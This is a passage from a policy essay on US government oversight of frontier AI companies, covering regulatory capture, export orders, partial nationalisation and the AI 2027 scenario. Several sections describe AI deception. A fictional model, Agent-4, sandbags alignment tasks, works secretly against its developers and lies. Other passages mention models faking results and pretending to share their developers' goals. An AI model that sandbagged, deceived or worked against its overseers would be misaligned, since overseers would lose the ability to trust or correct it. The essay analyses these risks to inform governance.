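Pretraining scores may help because a model that has only learned to predict text, without reinforcement learning, has probably had less opportunity to learn to fake a result. But these scores don't show whether the finished model can be trusted.

OpenAI has partly stopped using capability levels to decide when precautions apply. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs a safety review to pass from research to internal use, and another before it reaches customers. Frontier training now runs without live internet access. A precaution that applies to every frontier model does not depend on anyone interpreting test results correctly, though companies will accept it only if the burden is fairly small.

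### Honouring a trigger when it costs something

Companies have accepted some real burdens. OpenAI did not restart its largest planned training run until 28 August, and it later held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent extra computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. But OpenAI decided for itself when to resume, and it began rewriting the framework in the same month that a model first seemed to reach the top level. Rewriting it after such a failure was sensible, but it also shows that a company can change a voluntary commitment just when it begins to constrain the company.

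Most of these commitments have escape clauses. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar protection, provided the overall risk does not rise. Karnofsky defended escape clauses on the grounds that careful companies would otherwise fall behind careless ones. Anthropic promised in its 2024 policy to pause when its safeguards were not ready, but weakened that promise in February 2026. If every company's promise depends on what its rivals do, one company that defects can release all the others from their promises. A trigger set in law would avoid this problem among American companies, but not between American and Chinese companies.

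In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would include "speed limits" to stop AI from improving itself without human control. Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research to make later ones more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that only Anthropic knew the original date and only Anthropic will decide when it is ready. The criticism is fair in that the public can't check the dates, but METR's team, which has nearly the same access as an employee, might be able to.

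Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees no explanation of how Amodei would find that out. This if-then commitment has no measurable condition, and the people who would have to judge whether it is met have the most to lose from stopping.

Another danger is that people get used to each capability as it arrives. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, argues that someone writing triggers for a pause in 2020 would have included AI behaving deceptively or pretending to share its developers' goals, and that models have now done this or come close. The post chooses these triggers in hindsight, so nobody has broken a promise. But it makes a good case for writing triggers down early, before the people who must enforce them get used to the danger.

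Officials may also hesitate to tighten controls, because they want American companies to stay ahead of China and a false alarm would be embarrassing. American banking law offers a precedent for limiting their discretion. After regulators let failing savings banks stay open in the 1980s, Congress passed a law in 1991 that requires regulators to act as a bank's capital falls below set levels. At the lowest level, they generally have 90 days to take the bank over or close it, unless they document why another course would be better. After the 2008 crisis, the Government Accountability Office found that these triggers often worked too late, because a bank's capital tends to fall only after the bank is in trouble. An AI law could borrow the requirement to act but use earlier warnings. The next step of control would then begin automatically unless a named official signed and published a reason for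 waiving it.

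## Capture in both directions between AI companies and security agencies

Almost every control described so far, from the June review to automatic triggers, relies on officials to use it for the public's benefit. They may instead use it to help the companies they oversee, or to make those companies serve an agency's own purposes. Economists have spent half a century studying how industries win over their regulators, which they call regulatory capture.

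### What counts as capture

George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He thought the incentives favoured industry, because a few companies gain a lot from a favourable rule while everyone else loses a little. He did not think regulators were necessarily corrupt, as *Regulatory Capture* (2026) explains. Suppose a weaker safety rule saves five companies $200 million each and costs 130 million households $10 each. The country loses $300 million overall, but each company gains enough to pay for a team of lobbyists, while each household has little reason to fight over $10.

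In Stigler's account, companies often wanted strict regulation, since established firms can use a licence requirement to keep out newcomers. Wei, Ezell and colleagues write in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) that most commentators on AI mean this when they talk about capture. They define capture more broadly, as industry influence that results in a policy harmful to the public interest, so it also covers companies that lobby for weaker rules. Successful lobbying for a good policy does not count. The definition is hard to apply because people disagree about the public interest. The experts interviewed for the paper named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

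An agency captures a company when it gets the company to serve the agency's ends at the expense of the public or the company's customers. In 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make a flawed random-number generator the default in one of its products. Encryption depends on unpredictable numbers, so the flaw could have let the agency read messages that customers thought were safe. RSA denied knowingly weakening the product.

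To outsiders, ordinary cooperation can look much like either kind of capture, because in all three cases companies and agencies meet, share information and hire each other's staff. Some kinds of evidence would help distinguish them, but none would be conclusive alone.

| Evidence | Ordinary cooperation | Company has captured the agency | Agency has captured the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of similar companies | The same | Better for the company with influence | Worse for a company that refuses |
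| Reasons for decisions | Officials publish them, and they fit the facts | Officials repeat the company's arguments without checking them | Officials withhold them or change them later |
| Disagreements | Each side sometimes gives way | Officials almost never overrule the company | The company gives up things that no law requires |

### What the research on company influence found

In January and February 2024, Kevin Wei held 17 online interviews with AI policy experts, mostly in the United States. The experts included congressional staff, academics and people from think tanks, but nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Wei showed them a list of ways companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most. Two of his colleagues then independently sorted the answers into categories.

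| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (deciding which problems and solutions officials discuss) | 15 |
| Advocacy (lobbying, private meetings, dinners) | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Information management (withholding or selecting facts) | 9 |
| Status (officials defer to famous or expert executives) | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

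Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about the companies' influence. The majority feared weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought such barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. The counts measure how many experts considered a channel important, not how much it changed any policy. Giving the experts a list may also have prompted some answers.

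*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) instead reports signs of capture in 100 news articles, with 249 instances of 27 mechanisms ranging from bribery to hype. Researchers had already shared 25 of the articles with each other, and the other 75 were Reuters coverage from late 2023 to early 2025. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the first group but only 3 per cent of the Reuters articles, so the result depends heavily on who chose the articles. Two people coded each article, and for 35 of the 100 they chose no mechanism in common before discussing their answers. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture there is. Many of their instances would also fail Wei and colleagues' test, because a company can exaggerate its technology without changing any policy.

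Neither study covers the events of 2026, when intelligence and military agencies became much more involved.

### Lobbyists, experts and changes of job

The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and industry hired 85 per cent of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. They add that companies that support regulation in public often support it much less in private.

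For frontier models, control of technical information probably matters more than the number of lobbyists. A former congressional staffer told Wei that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they have far more data than anyone else. The staffer compared this to arguing with the military about strategy using the military's own statistics. Governments could hire more experts, but they struggle to match private salaries, according to a policy brief from Mila, a Quebec research institute. Academics could help, but they are not wholly independent. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a large majority of computer science faculty have at some point worked for big technology companies or received money from them.

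Some officials and executives move between government and industry, a pattern known as the revolving door. Wei and colleagues report that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. Birhane and colleagues found ten prominent cases in their articles, six American, three British and one French. In four of them, the official still had a stake in a company while in office.

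The AI Action Plan of July 2025 shows how hard it is to draw conclusions from such connections. David Sacks, a technology investor, was Trump's AI adviser, and a podcast he co-hosts helped host the launch, according to CBS News' *White House unveils U.S. strategic plan on AI. Here's what it includes*. The plan told agencies to take a state's AI rules into account when distributing federal money. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that this closely matched what several large companies had asked for. But Congress had recently considered a similar measure, and officials said the plan also drew on advice from academics and civil society groups, according to Eadicicco and Duffy's *Trump reveals plan to win in AI* (2025). The administration already disliked regulation, so the companies may have asked for something it wanted to do anyway.

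Companies have also drafted rules for themselves. Three of them commented jointly on the unpublished June framework and won a concession on testing with users, and Anthropic has circulated its own bill. These efforts are hard to fit into Stigler's account, because the bill's most restrictive duties fall on large companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. It warns that teachers, lawyers, healthcare businesses and others whose work AI threatens might capture a central regulator instead. Anthropic's bill is closer to what Wei's experts feared, because it would replace state rules on audits and incident reporting with a federal power that is hard to use.

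### Generals on boards and executives in uniform

Defence contracts influence AI companies mainly through their terms and the access they give to classified work. The money matters less, because the 2025 agreements were worth at most $200 million each, a small sum for the companies involved.

Personal connections also run from the agencies to the companies. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, about four months after he stopped running the NSA. OpenAI had good reason to want him, because few people know more about foreign hackers. Two years later, Trump's order put the NSA's director in charge of deciding which models count as covered. That makes a former director more useful to any company awaiting the decision. He might help OpenAI influence the NSA, or make OpenAI more willing to do what the NSA wants.

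In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the reserve to get part-time advice on commercial technology. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research. Days later the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. In July it gave agreements of the same size to Anthropic, Google and xAI, none of which had an executive among the four, which weakens the suspicion that the commissions helped OpenAI win its contract. A more serious concern is that an executive who is also an officer may find it harder to object if the military wants to use his company's models in a way the company's rules forbid.

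### Pressure without an order

Officials can also use threats to influence companies. In October 2026 the Cato Institute argued that the government had imposed many duties on AI companies without defining its own powers. Nobody had specified which agency judges whether a company has kept its commitments, or at what point it has broken them, and officials did not have to publish their reasons. Cato cited a warning from Emil Michael, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, that the government would probably impose export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". It called this possible "jawboning", meaning official pressure on a private company without a formal order. It added that a president could use the same vague powers to punish a company for a chatbot he considered "too woke".

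Anthropic and one of its customers both sued in 2026, so Cato goes too far when it claims that a company has no way to turn to the courts. But a telephone call may not produce a decision that a judge can review.

Such pressure seems to have worked even before the June order. *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (Axios, 2026), which relied on anonymous sources, reported that AI companies were cooperating with the White House in early May partly to avoid "more draconian steps".

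### The national champions plan

Officials can reward companies as well as threaten them. *The Wall Street Journal* revealed in mid-November that the administration intended to name more than two dozen American companies as AI "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’* (Stan, 2026). The administration would help them sell packages of American chips, models and other products to foreign buyers who might otherwise choose Chinese ones. Champions could get faster export licences, federal financing and government support abroad, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI*.

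The label "national champion" is confusing because the government has already used it for foreign companies. Its National Champions Initiative is meant to bring partner countries' leading AI firms into American export packages, MeriTalk reported. American companies would benefit through a separate scheme, the American AI Exports Program, which had received 78 applications from groups of companies by July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick makes the final decisions (International Trade Administration, 2026).

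Officials have a lot of discretion in choosing AI export packages. Commerce published the criteria in April in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). They must decide whether a package serves the national interest, but they use no fixed scoring formula and may weigh the criteria differently each time. A chosen package may get priority in licensing reviews, though the notice guarantees neither a licence nor financing.

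Governments often promote exports, and a scheme with no limit on the number of winners is a fairly weak way to reward friends. Anthropic's place on the reported list also suggests Commerce was not simply rewarding obedience, since the Pentagon still excluded the company from its work. But the plan would give Lutnick more influence over the companies. The department that could speed up a company's foreign sales also tests its models and took two of them offline in June. *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) had already described three overlapping roles for the government, and this plan would add a fourth, selling the companies' products abroad. Officials who have promoted a model to allied governments will be reluctant to announce that it is dangerous.

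### How secrecy and dependence reinforce each other

Secrecy makes both kinds of capture harder to detect. Because the cyber benchmark is classified and the White House has not published the framework, a start-up, an academic or an ordinary member of Congress cannot tell whether officials treated a company too gently or too harshly. CAISI's published reviews gave outsiders something to check until officials told it to stop.

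Security agencies come to need the AI companies' models and engineers, and the companies come to need the agencies to clear their releases, approve their customer lists and warn them about foreign spies. A company that exposed an official's abuse of power would put its next release at risk, and an official who exposed a company's weak safeguards might embarrass a military supplier. Both may therefore keep quiet about faults the public would want to know about, even if neither has set out to deceive anyone.

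Rivalry makes capture harder, because AI companies compete with each other and agencies disagree. The NSA reportedly deployed an Anthropic model while the Pentagon was trying to get rid of the company. Open conflict also makes evidence public. Anthropic's lawsuit revealed that Michael wrote the Pentagon's risk memo while he was negotiating with the company. If Anthropic had quietly accepted the terms, the memo might never have come out.

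### The Pentagon dispute

Hegseth's campaign against Anthropic in February looks like an attempt by an agency to capture a company. He wanted Anthropic to drop two safety limits that no law forbade, and when it refused, he tried to cut it off from every military contractor.

Tsiporah Fried of the Hudson Institute, a think tank that favours a strong national defence, gives a more innocent explanation. Fried argues in *Who Governs the Machine?* that the dispute was about who decides, and that the Pentagon was worried about the precedent. Words such as "weapon" and "human in the loop" are vague, so a supplier that enforces them makes military and political judgements. If suppliers set different limits, an operation may satisfy one company's rules and break another's. A supplier that can cut off an essential system also gains power over the government.

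The argument about vague terms is the best of these, because Anthropic and the Pentagon could honestly have disagreed about what counted as an autonomous weapon. The argument about cutting off supplies is weaker here, since Anthropic could not switch off a model running on Pentagon systems. All three are good reasons to choose another supplier, which the Pentagon was free to do, but they do not explain Hegseth's wider boycott.

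The attempt to capture Anthropic failed, and the company kept its limits but lost the work. Whether the attempt to capture OpenAI succeeded depends on contract terms that are mostly unpublished.

### The June export order

The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline could be an example of capture in either direction. Amazon reportedly contacted the White House, which could suggest that one company used the state against another. But Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and stood to lose from the shutdown, and Kessler denied that a call had prompted the order.

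There is better evidence that the government was using its power over Anthropic. Anthropic got its models back after making promises that no law required, and Commerce took no action against the rival models that Anthropic said could find the same flaws.

Fried also offers an innocent explanation for this episode. She treats the order as an extension of U.S. policy on advanced chips, which is meant to keep strategic technology from China even when this does some harm to allies. The request to OpenAI two weeks later supports her explanation, as does how quickly Lutnick lifted the controls.

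The commitments may also have benefited the public, since government engineers who test a hacking model early may find faults that its developer missed. If so, officials pressured Anthropic without capturing it, because Wei and colleagues count influence as capture only when the result is harmful. But the same method would work just as well for a harmful demand. Anthropic's promise to show officials its threat reports before publication seems the most open to misuse, since an agency could use it to delay a report that embarrassed the government.

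### Remedies

Published criteria would let outsiders check whether officials treat similar companies alike. But criteria alone would not be enough because, as the export programme shows, officials can justify almost any choice by weighing them differently each time. Officials would also need to publish their reasons for each decision, with secret details removed.

Courts can stop an unlawful order, but the government can withdraw it before a judge rules, as it did in June. Informal threats are even harder to challenge. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private parties to punish speech they dislike. A company could rely on that ruling if officials threatened it over its chatbot's opinions, but it would have a much weaker claim if they threatened it over its security. Congress could help by requiring officials to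 record any request to delay or restrict a model and report it within days to the relevant committees, which can read classified material. But companies lobby Congress too, and some of Wei's experts thought the revolving door was already busiest there.

Several overseers are harder for a company to capture than one, provided they are independent of one another. The Super Intelligence Force brings officials from the Pentagon, the FTC and other agencies into one group that answers to the President, so pressure from him could reach all of them at once. State attorneys general and outside evaluators do not answer to him, which is a reason to be wary of federal bills that would override state audit rules.

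Congress could also separate promotion from regulation. The Atomic Energy Commission once both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics thought it neglected safety, and in 1974 Congress gave the regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A similar law could move CAISI out of the Commerce Department, so that the department no longer tests models it helps to sell.

Limits on changing jobs are the most difficult remedy to design. Federal law bars former officials for life from lobbying the government on a specific contract or case they handled, and senior ones must wait a year before lobbying their old agency on anything. But they can join a company at once and advise it in private. A longer ban would close that gap, but it would also discourage the people the government most needs. One expert told Wei that most credible leaders on AI policy have ties to industry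 or would seek a job there after leaving government. When the White House removed Collin Burns, CAISI lost someone who knew how frontier models work. A rule that made him sell any shares and stay out of decisions about Anthropic, his former employer, would have dealt with the conflict and let him stay, if CAISI had enough other experts to make those decisions.

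## Whether partial control can last as AI approaches human-level ability

Partial control might not last long, even if no company captures the officials who exercise it. As models improve, the government might take over the companies, or it might keep formal powers that are no longer effective. Cheng and Katzke called total nationalization a last resort because they expected lesser measures to be enough. That expectation is hardest to defend for models close to AGI.

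### When a takeover is worth it

A government will stop short of taking over frontier AI companies as long as it thinks the disruption would outweigh the benefit of added control. A takeover would add little control if officials already test every model, guard the weights and approve the customers, but it would add a lot if those measures failed or officials stopped trusting them.

Suppose Washington considers buying out OpenAI at the $1.4 trillion valuation the company is seeking, and expects this to cut the chance of some disaster by 5 percentage points more than existing controls do. Counting only the compensation, the purchase makes sense if officials would pay more than $28 trillion (1.4 ÷ 0.05) to avoid the disaster, which is roughly a year of US economic output. Nobody would pay that much to prevent an ordinary cyberattack, but many people would to avoid losing a major war or losing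 control of superintelligence. Congress would have to find the money for compensation, but that money would only move from taxpayers to shareholders, whereas months of research lost because of the buyout would be a loss to the country as a whole.

As AI becomes more capable, additional government control becomes more valuable, because a stolen or uncontrolled model could do more harm. For a while, disrupting the companies also becomes more harmful, because more of the economy depends on them. But the government, which needs the researchers' cooperation today, would need it much less if AI systems did most of the research. The benefits of additional control could therefore quickly come to outweigh the drawbacks as AI nears human-level ability.

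### Growth into full control

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected fear to overwhelm every concern about cost. He compared AI to Covid, which almost nobody in American government took seriously in late February 2020. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10 per cent of GDP. The government moved more slowly on the atomic bomb, his other precedent. Einstein's letter reached the President in 1939, but the full-scale effort began only in December 1941, and the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got just $6,000 for his research. Aschenbrenner thought the government would take charge of AI either way, and that an earlier start would be safer.

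In a comment on Cheng and Katzke's paper, Akash made a similar objection. Akash thought their legal and economic obstacles would matter for a normal technology, but that a government very worried about superintelligence would find a way round them, leading to full nationalization or something equivalent in practice. The reply conceded that total nationalization might be the eventual outcome, but predicted that policymakers would need perhaps three to five years to become as worried as AI safety researchers. In the meantime they would try many lesser measures, whose success would help determine whether the government went further. This answer works only if AI takes that long to become dangerous.

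The Cairo Review describes the same path in three stages. Officials first get to see what the companies are doing, then make some training and releases conditional on their permission, and then build the companies into defence work. Formal nationalization becomes a serious option only if all this disappoints them or a crisis hits. The essay lists four events that could push Washington towards the third stage or beyond:

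- a model crosses a widely recognised threshold, especially if its own developer calls general release unsafe;
- officials learn too late about a major training run, jump in capability or deployment;
- the military comes to depend on frontier models;
- a rival state makes a breakthrough or gives its military such models.

Milder versions of the first three have already happened. Anthropic held back an early Mythos model, officials learned of the Hugging Face attack only afterward, and the NSA reportedly uses Mythos. The government responded during the year with a review, an export order, investigations and a voluntary accord, but it did not take over any company. That supports Cheng and Katzke's view so far, though none of these events was frightening enough to test Akash's claim.

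The government might also gain full control without announcing it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* describes a monopoly on computing power that the President might create under the Defense Production Act. The companies would stay in private hands. Another reader of Cheng and Katzke's paper wondered whether officials could get the same degree of control through informal and mostly unannounced pressure, and a later forum post, *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, also argues that official measures are only some of the options. Ownership is therefore a poor test of whether control is still partial. A better test is whether a company can refuse a demand and survive, as Anthropic did in February.

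### Oversight that becomes a formality

Control could also fail if companies learn to satisfy officials without achieving what the controls are for. jhallard argues that officials can barely observe what keeps a company at the frontier, such as how fast its researchers turn an idea into the next model, but can observe benchmark scores, compliance checklists, audit trails and willingness to agree to terms. Companies that depend on the government will start to aim for those measures, much as defence contractors put factories where they will please members of Congress. jhallard expects strong private demand to limit the damage, since ordinary customers will keep choosing models that work. But customers are poor judges of safety, because they cannot see whether a model is deceptive.

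Overseers may also fall behind. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025, people need several days to check the research an AI does in one. If it takes three days, a reviewer will have checked only ten days' work after a month and will need another 60 days to check the rest. The fictional company uses an older model to help with the checking, which keeps the workload manageable but leaves people understanding even less of the work. An inspector in that position could complete every required review on time without knowing whether the model was safe.

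### Work that stays inside the company

A release veto does not restrict a model that the company never releases. In the same scenario, a leading company called OpenBrain uses its best models mainly to do AI research. It has promised to share models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but the agreement covers only external deployment, so in May 2027 the British still do not know what the company has.

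AI 2027 describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that sells a cheaper, weaker version of its best model. Outside evaluators get a week with this version before release and find that, after some retraining, it is alarmingly good at helping amateurs design a bioweapon. Their evaluation covers the product but not the stronger model, which stays in-house, where hundreds of thousands of copies are building its successor.

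A real company cannot keep all its models to itself, because it needs revenue to pay for computing power, but it can sell its second-best model, as the fictional OpenBrain does. Whether partial control can last became a more pressing question in July 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter claiming that the companies were close to fully automating AI research. They asked the US government to build the capacity to pace that research through international coordination. In a 2026 report on these claims, IFP, a Washington think tank, found empirical support for rapid progress towards automation. It said that people understand much less about how much automation would speed up AI progress or how dangerous it would be, but still thought some preparation was justified.

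Rules can cover companies' internal use of their AI models, as the FRONTIER Act would, and overseers inside a company can observe it. Internal use is therefore an easier problem to solve than the decay of oversight, as long as the government does not rely on release reviews alone.

### What keeps control partial

The best reason to expect partial control to last is that a takeover could destroy what the government wants. Much of a company's skill is tacit knowledge, which people learned by doing and never wrote down. jhallard imagines the government forcing Anthropic to retrain a model so that it stops refusing military requests. The staff comply, but the job takes twice as long as usual because people stop working late and write memos to protect themselves. Three or four senior people leave within a month, probably starting with alignment researchers. Investors become nervous, and the company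 struggles to pay for computing contracts worth billions of dollars. The government has to rescue it and gets seats on the board of a company that has fallen behind.

The researchers in this example can easily leave. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and many leading researchers are already rich. Hiring them individually may not help either, since by early 2026 Meta had offered some of them tens of millions of dollars without catching up with the leading companies. Anthropic grew during its dispute with the Pentagon, but this did not test the theory because nobody forced its engineers to do anything. The government does have some hold over researchers, because many need visas.

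Dependence on irreplaceable researchers may not protect the companies from a takeover for long. jhallard notes that they are trying hard to automate their own research. A company that depends on 200 such researchers breaks under pressure, but one that depends on 15 executives and a largely automated research operation would look more like a defence contractor, and officials know how to deal with executives. The government could wait until a takeover would do little damage, which jhallard calls "nationalization by patience". Partial control would then be stable only until AI reached roughly the level at which the government most wanted full control.

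The practical and legal obstacles that Cheng and Katzke listed mainly protect successful companies. In jhallard's example, government pressure lowers the company's value until a rescue looks reasonable. The American precedents in which the government took the most control, such as General Motors, were also rescues.

Courts can act quickly. Judge Lin blocked most of the measures against Anthropic 23 days after Hegseth signed the designation, although her final ruling took another five months. Courts are a good defence against a president who acts alone, as Truman did with the steel mills. If Congress authorised a takeover and paid for it, judges would have far fewer grounds to block it. Aschenbrenner expects Congress to take part, since he thinks the project will need trillions of dollars.

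Competition makes taking over any single AI company less useful to the government. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI signed its own agreement within hours, so the government had little reason to seize Anthropic for its models. To control the whole frontier, the government would have to take over several companies at once or shut some down. Competition would protect companies less if one pulled far ahead, because the government would then need to take over only that one.

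### How far models advance during a review

Critics of government review often worry that AI moves too fast for it. A rough way to check is to estimate how much the length of task that AI can complete grows during a review. If that length doubles every *d* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) during a review of *t* days. AI 2027 cites a doubling time of four months since 2024, and in January 2026 METR put it at 89 days. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a companion post to the IFP report, gives longer doubling times of five months for cybersecurity and seven for software development.

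| Doubling time | Growth during a 30-day review | Growth during a 90-day review |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 26% | 102% |
| 4 months | 19% | 67% |
| 5 months | 15% | 51% |
| 7 months | 10% | 34% |

Suppose a company's best model can handle ten-hour tasks when a review begins, and the four-month doubling time is right. The company's best model could then handle tasks of about 11.9 hours after a 30-day review, or 16.7 hours after a 90-day review. The difference between the review periods in Trump's rejected draft and the order he signed therefore amounts to almost five hours of task length.

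The review is still useful because the model does not change while officials test it, so their results still apply. If every release waits 30 days, the public stays 30 days behind and the delay does not grow. Task length is also a poor measure of danger. A model might handle tasks 19 per cent longer without gaining any new ability to make weapons, or gain such an ability with hardly any change in task length. The trend is also an average over many models, while a single company's models improve in jumps.

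Fast AI progress is a bigger problem for slow institutions than for short reviews. At the four-month rate, the length of tasks AI can handle would double about once during the Super Intelligence Force's 120 days. A law that took two years to pass would come after six doublings, when AI could handle tasks 64 times as long. This is one reason to write triggers in advance, as in the ladder of rules that tighten as capability increases.

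The figures would change again if AI sped up its own development. *AI 2027* depicts overall progress running at five times its normal speed by June 2027. If task length grew five times faster too, it would double about every 24 days. It would then grow by 135 per cent during a 30-day review and thirteenfold during a 90-day review. The reviewers might still be right about the model they tested, but the company would be using a very different one.

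### The oversight committee in AI 2027

The scenario shows partial control growing one step at a time. In February 2027 an aide gives the President a memo with options up to full nationalization. Advisers from the technology industry tell him that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", so he only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's Pentagon contract. China then steals the weights of the company's latest model, and military and intelligence staff join its security team. By May the contract requires security clearances for everyone who works on the models. By August officials have a contingency plan to use the Defense Production Act to give OpenBrain the data centres of its American competitors.

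In October a whistleblower leaks a memo to *The New York Times* showing that OpenBrain's researchers suspect their newest model, Agent-4, of secretly working against them. When they add random noise to its computations, it does better on some alignment tasks, as though it had been using its intelligence to do them badly. Other tests show it thinking about deception much more than its work requires. The government is alarmed by this and by the company's growing power, so it expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. It considers replacing the chief executive but drops the idea after employees protest.

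Some researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that China is only two months behind. AI 2027 has two endings from this point. In one, the company races on and a later AI kills everyone. In the other, the committee votes six to four to slow down. It cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate, brings in dozens of outside researchers, and shuts the model down after they catch it lying.

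Control changes in the slower ending. OpenBrain has lost ground to China, so the President uses the Defense Production Act to close the AGI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and sell it most of their computing power. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent. The leaders of the five companies agree in return for a place in the new project. The enlarged committee, with five to ten executives and five to ten officials, must approve any change to the document that sets out the AI's goals. Members can also read each other's conversations with the AI, so that none can secretly use it against the others.

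The authors call this a form of soft nationalization. All the companies presumably still have private owners, but five of them can no longer do their most important work. If the test of control is whether a company can refuse, the committee's success leads to something close to full control.

The committee also has serious weaknesses from the start. Government staff have been on OpenBrain's security team for about eight months, but their job is to prevent theft, and the public learns about Agent-4 from a leak. Several committee members would lose power if the company slowed down. The committee also has to outwit a model that is better than any human at AI research. Agent-4 may be much worse at office politics than at research, but a real committee could not count on that.

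The story is also generous about the employees' influence. Most of them have contributed little since June, yet their protests save the chief executive's job. If jhallard is right, they should have lost influence as they became less useful. AI 2027 is fiction and states that it does not endorse many of the choices in either ending. It shows how one measure can lead to the next, but it is not evidence that the committee would work.

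### What the authors proposed later

AI Futures Project has since changed one of the scenario's main assumptions. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (January 2026) gives OpenBrain two strong competitors, each only a month behind, because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead by then. A committee inside one company would be much less useful in that world. A 30-day pause would erase OpenBrain's whole lead, and the company that took the lead might be less careful. Officials would need similar power over all three companies at once.

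In July the group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes as a wish list, not another prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow AI research, force companies to be more open, and spread power across more companies and countries. Larsen told Axios development should take "many, years, maybe a decade or so". The plan is nearly the opposite of the slower ending in *AI 2027*, where the government closes five projects and gives their computers to one company.

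In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview recorded in late July, Kokotajlo still argued that superintelligence was probably only a few years away. In August his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for domestic regulation, and on 30 September he testified to a Senate subcommittee. The group still wants government control, but wants it to slow AI development as well as oversee it.

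### Policy reversals in 2026

The Trump administration alternately tightened and loosened its control in 2026. Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models in February, but by April the NSA was reportedly deploying one. In June he disclaimed any licensing of new models, and that same month Lutnick imposed and then lifted the export controls.

Steps towards government control can be reversed. Trump revoked Biden's reporting order in January 2025 and put no compulsory reporting in its place. But in 2026 some informal control outlasted the formal measures. After Lutnick lifted the export controls, Anthropic's new commitments remained, and he claimed the right to reimpose the controls. The Cairo Review expects soft nationalization to advance through improvised responses to crises more than through legislation, because each dispute gives agencies a reason to seek more influence over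 the next release. It also argues that unpredictable American intervention makes open models, especially Chinese ones, more attractive because users see them as harder for Washington to interfere with, which might restrain the agencies.

A year under one president is a small sample, but it suggests that government control can vary widely without reaching a takeover, and that much of it depends on what a few officials want in a given month. That makes it too unpredictable for companies to plan around or the public to rely on. Congress could make control steadier by passing a law, but the law would also give a later president who wanted a takeover a firmer starting point.

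### Whether a rival's progress forces escalation

Many arguments for full control ultimately cite the threat from China. *America's Superintelligence Project* claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer, and that the stakes are too high to leave things as they are. Aschenbrenner thought the discovery of such spying might finally prompt the government to step in. Nobody has published proof that the spying is this widespread, and if it is, a government project that hired the same researchers would still have to find the spies among them.

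The Cairo Review argues that Beijing prefers to steer its AI companies through registration rules, access to computing power and state contracts, because it too fears that a takeover would drive away the best engineers. Washington has no Chinese seizure to copy. But American control could alarm Beijing, which may see every tie between a US company and the state as part of a military project and tighten its own control in response.

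A rival's progress makes security more valuable to the government, but it also makes disruption more dangerous, because a small lead is easier to lose in a messy takeover. jhallard put the American lead at about seven months in early 2026 and warned that each month of turmoil at home would shrink it. Tighter control could slow China down if it is catching up mainly by stealing, but if it is catching up through its own research, a takeover would mostly slow down the Americans.

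In AI 2027, the theft of OpenBrain's model weights leads to tighter security at the company and American cyberattacks on its Chinese rival, but not to a government takeover. Washington merges the American AI projects later, to regain the lead it lost by slowing OpenBrain down for safety. A government that intended to slow its companies down near AGI would therefore face strong pressure to take them over as well, unless it had an agreement with China. OpenAI's Chris Lehane has suggested that the United States use its lead to build an international AI body, modelled on the nuclear inspectorate and possibly including China. In the scenario, China is interested in an arms control treaty because it fears losing the race, but its approaches to American diplomats fail.
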